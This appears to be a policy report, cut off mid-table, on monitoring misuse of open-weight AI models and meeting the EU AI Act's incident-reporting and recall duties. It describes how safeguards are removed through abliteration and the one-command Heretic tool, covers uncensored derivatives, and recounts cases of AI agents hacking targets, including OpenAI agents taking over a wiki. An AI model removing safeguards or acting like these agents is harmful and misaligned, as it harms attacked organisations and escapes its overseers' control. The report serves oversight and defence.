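Hugging Face publishes download counts and often shows which model a derivative came from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used such data to trace how downloads spread across families of models. Models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 per cent of downloads, and 7 per cent went to models at least two modifications away from the original. The makers of those later models may never have visited the original provider's page.

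Download counts are a rough measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another study of open models, notes that a company may download a model once and then serve it to any number of people, while automated software tests may repeatedly download a small model that nobody is using. Hugging Face's counts also exclude downloads from other platforms, such as the Chinese repository ModelScope. *The ATOM Report* nevertheless finds that download counts correlate strongly with the other available usage data, so a provider can use them to see which derivatives are spreading fastest.

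*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of two large studies that have counted models without safeguards. The researchers began with 1,218 models and 171 datasets that they had already labelled. They linked 17,104 models on Hugging Face to each other and to the datasets used to train them, then trained a program to infer from these links which other models lacked safeguards. The program can detect a model with a harmless-sounding name if its maker trained it on a known collection of harmful text. The researchers identified 11,598 models and checked a random sample of 84, all of which did lack safeguards. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the check does not show how many such models the method missed.

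The figure includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer published without safeguards. A provider needs a narrower count to measure how often people remove safeguards.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. It searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, copied the full repository lists of 15 prolific publishers, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 results. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 repositories of these models and 8,164 repositories of compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the classifications by hand. The word search would also miss modified models with neutral descriptions, and some repositories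 may hold the same weights.

Removing safeguards has become much easier. One common technique, abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse, without retraining. This took some expertise until late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command. 10a Labs found that new uncensored models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) reported that nine of the ten base models it studied already had public versions with refusals removed.

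Few of these models are likely to come from models with systemic risk. According to 10a Labs, 41 per cent of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the formula in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Larger models will probably have fewer derivatives, because fewer people can run them. The studies are therefore better evidence of how derivatives spread than of how many a provider with systemic-risk duties should expect.

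Such a provider's risk assessment should already have allowed for uncensored copies, so finding one should not be a surprise. The main concern is a derivative that can do more than the copy the provider itself retrained before release. The provider can look for one by testing the most downloaded derivatives every few months, along with any that score unusually well on public leaderboards. If one outperforms the retrained copy, the original assessment underestimated what an attacker could achieve, and the Model Report probably needs an update.

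### Looking for misuse in software, malware and forums

Public software shows some of what people build with derivatives. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The Dolphin family of models powered 30 per cent of the applications, largely because Ollama offers it by default. A provider could search for its own model's name in the same way with little effort, but people who intend serious harm are unlikely to publish their code.

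Searching malware can reveal model use by people who do not publish their work. Analysts write rules that match telltale text in files, such as a model's name, the address of an AI service or comments typical of machine-written code. The security company Arctic Wolf counted more than 22,000 distinct files that matched its AI-related rules between February 2025 and February 2026, including some with traces of DeepSeek models. A match can mean that a model wrote the code or that the malware calls a model while it runs. If an attacker ran a model on a private computer and cleaned up the code it wrote, the file may contain nothing that points to the model.

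Forums are a noisier source. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint collected over 22 million illicit posts that discussed or advertised AI in the first half of 2026. It also found that criminals increasingly run tools on their own machines, so they have less need for specialised services on underground networks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an analyst at the security company Halcyon who similarly says that criminals can download GLM-5.2 to build tools they once had to buy. As the models improve, providers may see less of this trade.

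In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that some underground services advertised their own model but ran on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. A provider that finds its model named in an advertisement therefore needs to confirm that the service runs on it.

### Cases that outsiders found

In most of the known cases, somebody other than the model's provider discovered the misuse.

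| Case | Model | Who found it | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team | Almost certainly not |
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | The security company ESET | No |
| Autonomous hacking agent, 2026 | A DeepSeek model | Unit 42 | Unclear, as the version is unnamed |
| Intrusions in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Threat-intelligence analysts | Borderline |
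| Model run in breached clouds, 2026 | Unnamed open-weight model | Google | Unknown |

According to the security site SnailSploit, the Russian hacking group APT28 used LameHug, malware that steals information, against Ukrainian government agencies. It sent requests through Hugging Face's programming interface to a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba could not see those requests, although the company serving the model could in principle have seen them. The model has 32 billion parameters and would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the Act's systemic-risk threshold, well above even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion.

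In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, ESET announced that it had found ransomware, called PromptLock, that used the smaller gpt-oss model. PromptLock reached the model through Ollama and had it write the attack scripts as the program ran, so no outside AI company would have seen the requests. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during their tests. No criminal had used it. To avoid sending the AI Office false alarms, a provider has to check who made such a program before concluding that anyone has suffered harm.

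According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, and the smaller one took roughly a tenth of that. At 50 per cent utilisation, training the smaller model, which PromptLock used, took about 4×10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the threshold.

Unit 42 found the DeepSeek-based agent by luck. Following an instruction from its operator, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's settings, target lists and session logs. The logs showed the agent choosing vulnerabilities, downloading published attack code and probing targets without further instructions. All of its autonomous attempts failed, but the attacker separately stole data from three organisations by working manually. If the attacker had run the model privately and the files had not been exposed, DeepSeek and Unit 42 might never have learned of the agent.

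The case that comes closest to involving a model in the systemic-risk class is a campaign that the security company Deepwatch attributes to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is close to the compute threshold, for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands.

Attackers also use models running on other people's computers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online, then uses them to steal passwords and other credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. A provider that traces such an attack to a particular copy of its model may therefore identify the victim instead of the attacker.

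None of these cases clearly involves a model above the threshold. This is only weak evidence that larger open models are safe from misuse, because private use leaves few traces and the largest models are recent. A Lawfare commentary offers another explanation, that ordinary hacking no longer needs the strongest models and a model that people can run locally, such as Qwen 3.6, is enough. If so, the provider of a systemic-risk model should look for attacks that smaller models could not have supported, because it would learn little from counting routine ones.

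### Whether watermarks and fingerprints survive

Monitoring would be easier if a provider could recognise its model's output, and watermarking is one way to do this. In a common design, the software that picks each word slightly favours a secret set of words, and a detector checks whether a text uses that set more often than chance would predict. The Code mentions watermarks as part of logging and metadata analysis.

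This design works on a hosted service but not on a downloaded copy, because the watermark comes from software around the model, which the user can leave out. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to produce watermarked text, but that it stops doing so after further fine-tuning on ordinary text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods against common changes to open models, including fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models, and found that the watermarks did not last.

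A fingerprint is a secret prompt that the provider trains the model to answer with a fixed, unusual reply. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 11 models and found that the reply survived later fine-tuning. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, Ran and colleagues, 2024) found that fingerprints of this kind also survived merging, while watermarks did not. These tests mostly concerned ordinary modifications, so they show less about whether a fingerprint would survive someone who knows it is there and tries to erase it.

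Fingerprints would help a provider check a seller's claim that an underground service runs on its model. The provider can send the secret prompt and look for the fixed reply. However, this requires access to the service, and a positive result identifies the model without revealing who uses it or for what. Each check may also expose the fingerprint, so a provider would be wise to train several into the model. Neither technique can show how many private copies exist.

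### Cooperation with repositories, hosts and large users

Other companies hold much of the information that a provider loses access to when it publishes a model. The Code's recitals recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, downstream modifiers and companies that build on the model, and mention information-sharing agreements. They do not specifically require such agreements, and no provision requires a repository or host to share its records with the provider.

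Repositories can supply download figures, links between models and complaints from users. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face restricted uncensored models only when users reported them, so a provider that relied on the repository for warnings might not get them for a long time. 10a Labs traced 52 per cent of compressed copies to three accounts. The largest of these accounts runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions, which a provider can read to see which derivatives people want, sometimes before they spread.

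Repositories also let a publisher put a model behind a gate, which records who asks for it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes five modified models behind a gate that required users to log in and share their contact details but approved requests automatically. This produced a list of users without limiting who could obtain the weights. Such a list is most useful to a provider for warning known users about a newly discovered danger. It will not include anyone who gets the files from another site, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

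Companies that host the model for paying customers are the best source on actual use. They can log requests just as the model's provider could on its own service, and the provider could ask them for regular counts of accounts closed for misuse, broken down by type. Sharing these counts would raise fewer privacy problems than sharing users' messages. This may be easier for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few organisations have the hardware to run them, so their providers could probably identify and contact each of the main hosts.

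Providers can also work with security companies. In the case that Unit 42 investigated, OpenAI had disabled an account that it linked to the attacker before Unit 42 shared its findings. An open-weight provider would often have no account to close, but it could help investigators work out whether its model was involved. It needs a published contact and staff who can answer investigators quickly, because the Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident start when the model's involvement is confirmed.

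Large users are harder to find unless the licence requires them to identify themselves. The user threshold in Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, incidentally identifies the very largest companies to Meta. A provider could also use the licence to require businesses to report serious incidents to it and to pass the same duty on to their customers. With such a term, the model might no longer count as free and open-source, but under the Act that would matter only if the Commission later removed it from the systemic-risk class.

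Enforcing such terms is difficult. Lin and colleagues found that applications broke the licence terms of at least 25.5 per cent of the uncensored open models they were built on. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Users like these will ignore a reporting clause. It could work with honest companies, which may run the model in hospitals, banks or power networks and are often the first to notice when it causes an accident. They will be more willing to report if the licence promises that the provider will not end their right to use the model because of a report.

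## Reporting serious incidents without access to logs

A provider may have only days to notify the AI Office after a company running a downloaded copy of its model tells it about an accident. Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to report relevant information about a serious incident, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

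### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
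- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers AI systems, but Article 55 is about models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office treats an incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model as serious if it leads to any of the harms listed in that definition. Recital 115 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*) supports this reading because it refers to the development or use of the model causing a serious incident.

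The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other reading. A provider could therefore argue that only AI systems can have serious incidents. A provider of open weights would gain little from this argument, because weights do nothing until someone builds a system around them. Harm from a downloaded copy is therefore almost always an incident of an AI system too.

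In the guidelines, the AI Office also considers that the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including theft of the weights and cyberattacks. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches. This seems to mean attacks on the provider. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it. Under that wording, a break-in that someone carries out with a downloaded copy is reportable if it is serious enough, though neither text explains how serious it must be. The difference matters for open weights because every misuse case in the previous section concerned hacking.

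The best-known incident of 2026 was also a break-in, in which OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the closest thing to an official explanation of the harms listed in the Act. It covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes models, so model providers can use it only as an analogy. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or corrupts essential records such as patient data beyond recovery. If a hospital restored everything from backups after a ransomware attack, the disruption would not qualify, though the attack could still be a serious cybersecurity breach. Serious harm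 to health includes conditions that require a hospital stay. For fundamental rights, the Commission treats only significant, large-scale interference as reportable.

The draft also proposes treating an AI system as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in its concrete form without the system. This test is useful in hacking cases, where an attacker could often have written similar malware by hand, because it depends on whether that particular attack would probably have happened without the model, not on whether some attack would have.

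Causation under the draft also requires that people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. An open-weight provider would have a weak argument that an attacker who strips out the safeguards goes beyond foreseeable misuse, because many people strip them out. The Code also requires the final report on an incident to describe any circumvention of safeguards, which would make little sense if circumvention took an incident outside the reporting duty.

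OpenAI's reporting in 2026 shows how uncertain the threshold for a serious incident still is. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the report OpenAI filed after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody had died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights law. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

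A provider that is unsure has good reason to report, because the Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, compares this principle to the GDPR's treatment of data-breach notices, which do not automatically lead to sanctions. The note cautions that the principle has yet to be proven in practice.

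The Code also uses "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The hacking agent that Unit 42 found running on a DeepSeek model is a plausible example, since all its autonomous attacks failed. A near miss alone does not require a report, but providers must consider near misses when they identify risks, review their Framework and decide whether to update the Model Report. The Code also lists near-miss data among the patterns that belong in a serious incident report, although Hennis treats near misses as something providers only track.

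### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 puts a different duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Suppose a company builds a recruitment program on an open-weight model, and the program rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The program's maker has to report this to the national market surveillance authority. An employer that discovers the problem must inform the maker immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft. Neither has to tell the provider of the underlying model, which may have to file its own report once it finds out.

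| | Model provider, under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Not listed |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach harms people across several member states |
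| The period starts when the provider becomes aware of | its model's involvement in the incident | the incident |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred |

Article 73 reports go to the member state where the incident occurred. Neither Article 55(1)(c) nor the Code's commitment on incidents has a similar geographical limit, and people run copies of open-weight models all over the world. Reporting a death outside the EU is the safer course, because the same copy could cause the same harm in Europe, although a provider could argue that such a death does not concern the AI Office.

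### The first report, the updates and the template

The Code sets deadlines in days for signatories, who may miss a first deadline only in exceptional circumstances. For other providers, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay", but the AI Office will probably compare their reporting with the Code.

After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting periods, the signatory may include them in its reports on the first incident, as long as it meets the deadlines for that incident. This could help a provider whose model is used in a series of attacks by one group.

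The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a set of fields that follow the Code's list of required information. The Commission expects the template to promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). act legal would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. A provider should therefore state which type of report it is submitting and give the dates of its earlier reports.

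Providers send the report through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents (see the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page). An authorised representative can submit it for a provider based outside the EU. The two-day deadline leaves little time to get access to the platform or decide who may sign, so a provider should settle both before it publishes the weights.

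### When the clock starts

Each of the Code's deadlines starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. This is the duty's central weakness for an open-weight provider, which could read about a blackout on the day it happens and have nothing to report for months because nobody knows which model wrote the attackers' code. A provider that hosts its model can search its logs for the attackers' requests, but an open-weight provider usually has to wait for someone else to find the connection. It will also have less to report if it doesn't look for connections itself.

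The provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof. The reporting period is best read as starting once the provider has a well-founded suspicion, for example from a credible security report that names its model. The wording is slightly awkward, because the same sentence starts the period only when the provider is aware of the model's involvement, and a provider that merely suspects involvement might say that it is not yet aware. But a provider that suspects its model caused a disruption also suspects that the model was involved. If it could wait until it was certain of that involvement, the words about suspicion would have almost no effect.

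The Code also sets a minimum for how much a provider must look for incidents. Signatories must consider the monitoring methods described in the previous section and must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream modifiers, companies that build on the model, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels where these exist. These parties may report to the provider or directly to the authorities.

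A signatory that deliberately avoids learning about incidents breaks the Code even if no reporting deadline ever starts. But the Code does not treat a provider as aware of something it should have discovered. Signatories commit to provide resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and their model's involvement, but the Code does not specify how often or how widely they must search. A provider could search the news once a month and claim to have complied.

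The prescribed sources are also weak for identifying the model, because police and journalists describe what happened to the victim and seldom know which model the attacker used. In the known misuse cases, specialists at security companies or at Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified it. Signatories would do better to put most of their effort into following these specialists' work, for example by subscribing to their reports and searching them for the names of the model and its popular derivatives.

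Public authorities may have the missing information long before the provider does. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, an electricity company must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Neither goes to the model's provider. According to the Commission's draft, for systems in energy, water and other sectors that already have their own reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Model providers can therefore expect the least help from Article 73 with the incidents they must report soonest.

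The AI Office could improve this without changing the law by agreeing with national cybersecurity teams that they will tell it about any model they identify. It could then inform the provider, which would start the reporting period. Reports from closed-model companies could also alert the AI Office to open models. Deepwatch described a campaign that combined DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code. If a similar campaign caused serious harm, Anthropic could learn about the open model from its own logs and mention it in its report.

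The duties to search for incidents and provide reporting channels are worth having, but they partly make up for the lack of logs only when incidents leave public traces. Until authorities share what they know, a low number of reports from an open-weight provider is very poor evidence that its model does little harm.

### Whether an altered copy is still the provider's model

The reporting duty applies when a signatory's own model was involved. If an attacker uses a fine-tuned copy with its safeguards removed, the provider may object that the copy is a different model made by someone else.

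The objection is reasonable if the modification crossed the one-third threshold, because the modifier then normally has its own duty to report. Below that threshold, there may be no other provider to report the incident. Recital 115 covers incidents that arise from use of the model, which under the Code includes use by others. Under the Code, signatories should also help downstream modifiers report incidents, which would be pointless if modification always ended the original provider's duty. A provider should therefore report incidents involving ordinary derivatives and explain in the report what the modifier changed.

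The provider also has to establish that the copy came from its model. The best evidence is a model file on a seized computer. If nobody has altered the file, its checksum will match the provider's. Otherwise, the provider can compare the weights directly, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. A secret fingerprint can also help, but only if investigators have a copy of the model they can run.

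A model's name in malware or in a settings file is weaker evidence, because anyone can type a name. Comments that look machine-written are weaker still, since many models write similar ones. A name may be enough for a reasonable suspicion if other facts support it, such as malware containing prompts in the model's prompt format. The provider should then report on time and state how strong the evidence is.

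According to the Code's recitals, information about an incident is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. An open-weight provider can prepare by keeping checksums of every version it has published and archiving the most widely used derivatives of its models. Repositories sometimes remove a derivative after an incident, and without an archived copy the provider could no longer test it. A provider that plans to ask a repository to delete a derivative should therefore save a copy first.

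### What the provider can put in the report

The Code requires providers to report nine items of information "to the best of their knowledge". The first report covers items 1 to 7, and the final report covers all nine.

| Item | Can a provider without logs supply it? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Usually, at least approximately | Victim, police, press |
| 2. Harm and victims | Usually | Victim, police, press |
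| 3. Chain of events | In part | Investigators |
| 4. Model involved | Yes, though perhaps not the exact version or derivative | Model file, settings, malware |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Only what others share | Investigators, security companies |
| 6. The provider's response | Yes | Its own decisions |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Yes | Its own judgement |
| 8. Root cause, with inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Rarely in full | Recovered logs, laboratory tests |
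| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | In part | Public sources, its hosted service |

A provider that lacks an item must say so in the report. A first report with several gaps can therefore still comply, which makes the duty workable for open-weight models. The provider should explain each gap rather than write "unknown", because a reason such as "the operator has not released the file" tells the AI Office whom to ask. The Code also requires more detail for more severe incidents, so the provider of a model that helped disable a power station would have to try harder to fill the gaps.

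Item 8 will normally stay incomplete. It requires the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. When someone runs a downloaded copy, normally only they have the inputs and outputs. The provider may still get them if the attacker was careless, as in Unit 42's case, where an exposed file server revealed the session logs. Malware that calls a model while it runs also usually contains its prompts, so anyone who has the file can read the inputs.

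If the provider cannot obtain logs, it can try to reconstruct what happened. It can run the derivative model with prompts a similar attacker might use and check whether it produces code like that recovered from the attack. Repeating the test on the original model would show whether its safeguards would have stopped the request, and testing an older or weaker model would show whether the attacker needed this one. These tests can establish what the model was able to do, but not what the attacker asked. Models normally vary their answers, so even the right prompt may not reproduce the code. The provider should label the result as a reconstruction.

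Item 9 is relatively easy to complete because it covers only patterns that the provider detected and can reasonably connect to the incident. These could include a rise in downloads of the derivative or failed attacks with the same tool. The provider should also include any similar requests to its hosted service, though they may come from different people.

### An incident on 1 March

In this example, the signatory from the earlier calendar published its weights on 1 February 2027. On 1 March, attackers use an altered copy of the model to write and run code that destroys an electricity substation's control equipment. Replacements will take more than a year to arrive, so the disruption is serious and probably irreversible. The operator warns the national authorities, but nobody but the attackers knows yet that an AI model was used.

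Investigators later seize a server with a model file on it. On 22 March, they tell the provider that the file appears to be a derivative of its model.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The attack |
| 2 March | Operator's early warning due under NIS2, if it noticed the attack at once |
| 4 March | Operator's fuller notice due |
| 22 March | The provider learns of its model's role |
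| 24 March | First report due, with items 1 to 7 |
| 21 April | First update due |
| 19 May | Second update due |
| 1 June | The provider resolves the incident |
| 31 July | Final report due, with all nine items |

In the first report, the provider can give the date and harm, name the model, describe the file and outline its response. It can also recommend that the authorities warn other operators who use the same control equipment. It probably cannot yet say which prompts the attackers used. The April and May updates should add the results of its tests on the derivative. A third update would be due on 16 June, but the provider need not send it because it resolved the incident two weeks earlier. Since 31 July is a Saturday, it should aim to finish the final report on Friday 30 July.

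The AI Office therefore receives the first report 23 days after the attack. If the attackers had used a hosted version and the provider had recognised the attack in its logs on 1 March, the report would have been due on 3 March. The provider in the example has still complied in full if it had been searching properly.

If a security company had published a credible analysis on 8 March that named the model, and the provider had read it that day, its report would have been due earlier, on 10 March. If the provider had missed the analysis, the deadline would still be 24 March, but the provider would have to show the AI Office that its searches were adequate.

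The deadline also depends on the type of harm. If engineers could have repaired the equipment within days, the attack would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due on 27 March. When the provider cannot tell which category applies, it should use the shorter deadline and correct the report later. The Commission's draft recommends the same for high-risk systems, whose providers should send an initial report within two days even if they do not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible.

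### When an incident is resolved

In the example, the provider resolves the incident on 1 June, but the altered copy still exists on other computers. If an incident counted as resolved only when nobody could use the copy again, the provider could never resolve it and would have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely.

The Code's glossary sets a lower bar, treating an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The test depends on the provider's actions, so an incident can be resolved even if copies of the model remain in circulation. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, not necessarily eliminating it.

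Under the definition, a provider cannot close the matter just by publishing a warning the day after its first report, because it must also assess the risk that remains. Before closing the substation case, the provider should at least have tested the derivative, given investigators and operators what they need to detect its use, asked the main repositories and hosts to remove it, and updated its risk assessment to assume that others will use it in the same way. It should list these steps in the final report, along with any that others refused to take.

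A second attack with the same copy would be a new incident and need its own first report, unless it fell within the reporting periods for the first incident. It would also be strong evidence that the earlier measures were inadequate. If the second attack came on 10 June, the provider would have to reconsider whether it had resolved the first incident, and it would be safest to resume the updates.

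A provider's duty to report serious incidents continues after it takes down the model's download page. Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the provider retires the model from the market, but the commitment on serious incidents covers the model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission understands to include its use. If a provider withdraws a model in 2028 and learns in 2030 that a copy has caused a death, it should still report it.

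If a provider has taken every step open to it and still considers the remaining risk unacceptable after a new assessment, it has assessed the risk but not adequately mitigated it. It should therefore treat the incident as unresolved, continue the four-weekly updates, and tell the AI Office which further measures only hosts, repositories or public authorities can take.

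## Acting when a published model's risk is no longer acceptable

A model that was safe enough to publish may later become too risky, for example because someone finds an easy way to restore knowledge the provider filtered out, or because attackers use a copy to cause serious harm. Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which governs the original decision to publish, then applies again. A signatory that no longer finds the risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment.

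*Article 93*, in the European Commission's official online text, also allows the Commission to request that any provider, including one that has not signed the Code, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article does not attach that condition to the harsher request for withdrawal or recall.

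Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. In urgent cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets it order interim measures, including a stop to a model's supply, on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

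These powers apply only to the provider, so the Commission cannot use them to order a repository, a hosting company or a user to delete a copy.

### What withdrawal and recall could mean for downloaded files

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop the supply of a system already in the supply chain. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers (people or organisations that use it professionally), take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 nevertheless refers to withdrawing or recalling "the model", and the Code's glossary defines neither term. The most natural approach is to apply the system definitions to models by analogy.

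Withdrawal fits open weights fairly well because the provider can delete its own files and ask others to stop distributing theirs. Recall fits badly because returning a file does not remove the user's copy, and ordinary weights have no built-in way for the provider to disable them. The provider can only ask each operator to take its copy out of service.

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall can qualify even if many copies survive. This makes the duty possible to fulfil, but it could also let a provider comply by issuing a recall that it expects everyone to ignore. Measure 4.2 limits this by requiring "appropriate" measures, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary to achieve their purpose. A short social media post would not be enough if the provider could have written to the companies that host the model.

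The Act's definition of recall for AI systems also covers only deployers, and private users do not count as deployers. By analogy, a model recall would not have to reach someone who runs the model at home as a hobby. The provider should still try to reach that person, because they can upload the file again.

Restriction is the mildest of the three measures. The Code's examples are changes to licences and usage restrictions. A provider could also require an identity check before download. The European Commission accepts this even under an open-source licence, provided the check does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

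Measure 4.2 requires signatories to ensure that a model's risks are acceptable before "proceeding" with its development, supply or use. This is hard to satisfy literally once the weights are published, because a provider can stop its own supply, hosting and further development but cannot undo the release. If the existing copies alone pose an unacceptable risk, the most sensible reading is that the provider must take every appropriate step and tell the AI Office plainly that the risk remains.

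### Earlier takedowns

Several developers have taken down published weights, but these cases set no precedent under the Act. Two predate the duties for general-purpose models, none clearly involved a model above the compute threshold, and there is no sign that a regulator ordered any of the removals.

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reports that the team apologised the next day for accidentally missing "toxicity testing", a required check. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that company policy requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. By then, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports, several people had downloaded the files and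 re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face.

The commercial host OctoAI also had the model. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI still offered it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for "WizardLM" might have missed it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, stayed on its original page much longer, until Runway removed the Hugging Face repository in August 2024. The reason is unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raises the possibility that it was the model's use in making child sexual abuse material, and describes the model as particularly implicated in producing it.

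A community account had a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Hugging Face by early September 2024. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page listed 2.36 million downloads of that copy. Another user's "archival re-upload", ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still online in July 2026, although its description lists the model as several major generations out of date.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator, on 25 August 2025. In a notice of 5 September, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had removed the code because it had found uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". A community version, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), dates its backup to 4 September, after the original repository and models disappeared.

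The latest case is Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image model. Microsoft released the weights on 22 July 2026, according to its *Mage* (2026), and they were gone from Hugging Face by about the end of that month. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* offers an unmodified copy under the original MIT licence, which allows redistribution, but gives no reason for the removal.

Copies survived in all four cases, which is good evidence that a takedown does not remove a model. The cases provide little evidence about whether a takedown reduces use, because none of the accounts includes an estimate of how many people would have downloaded the model if it had stayed up.

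### The steps a provider can take

| Step | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hosting the model and its files | The provider's customers and new visitors | Everyone who already has a copy |
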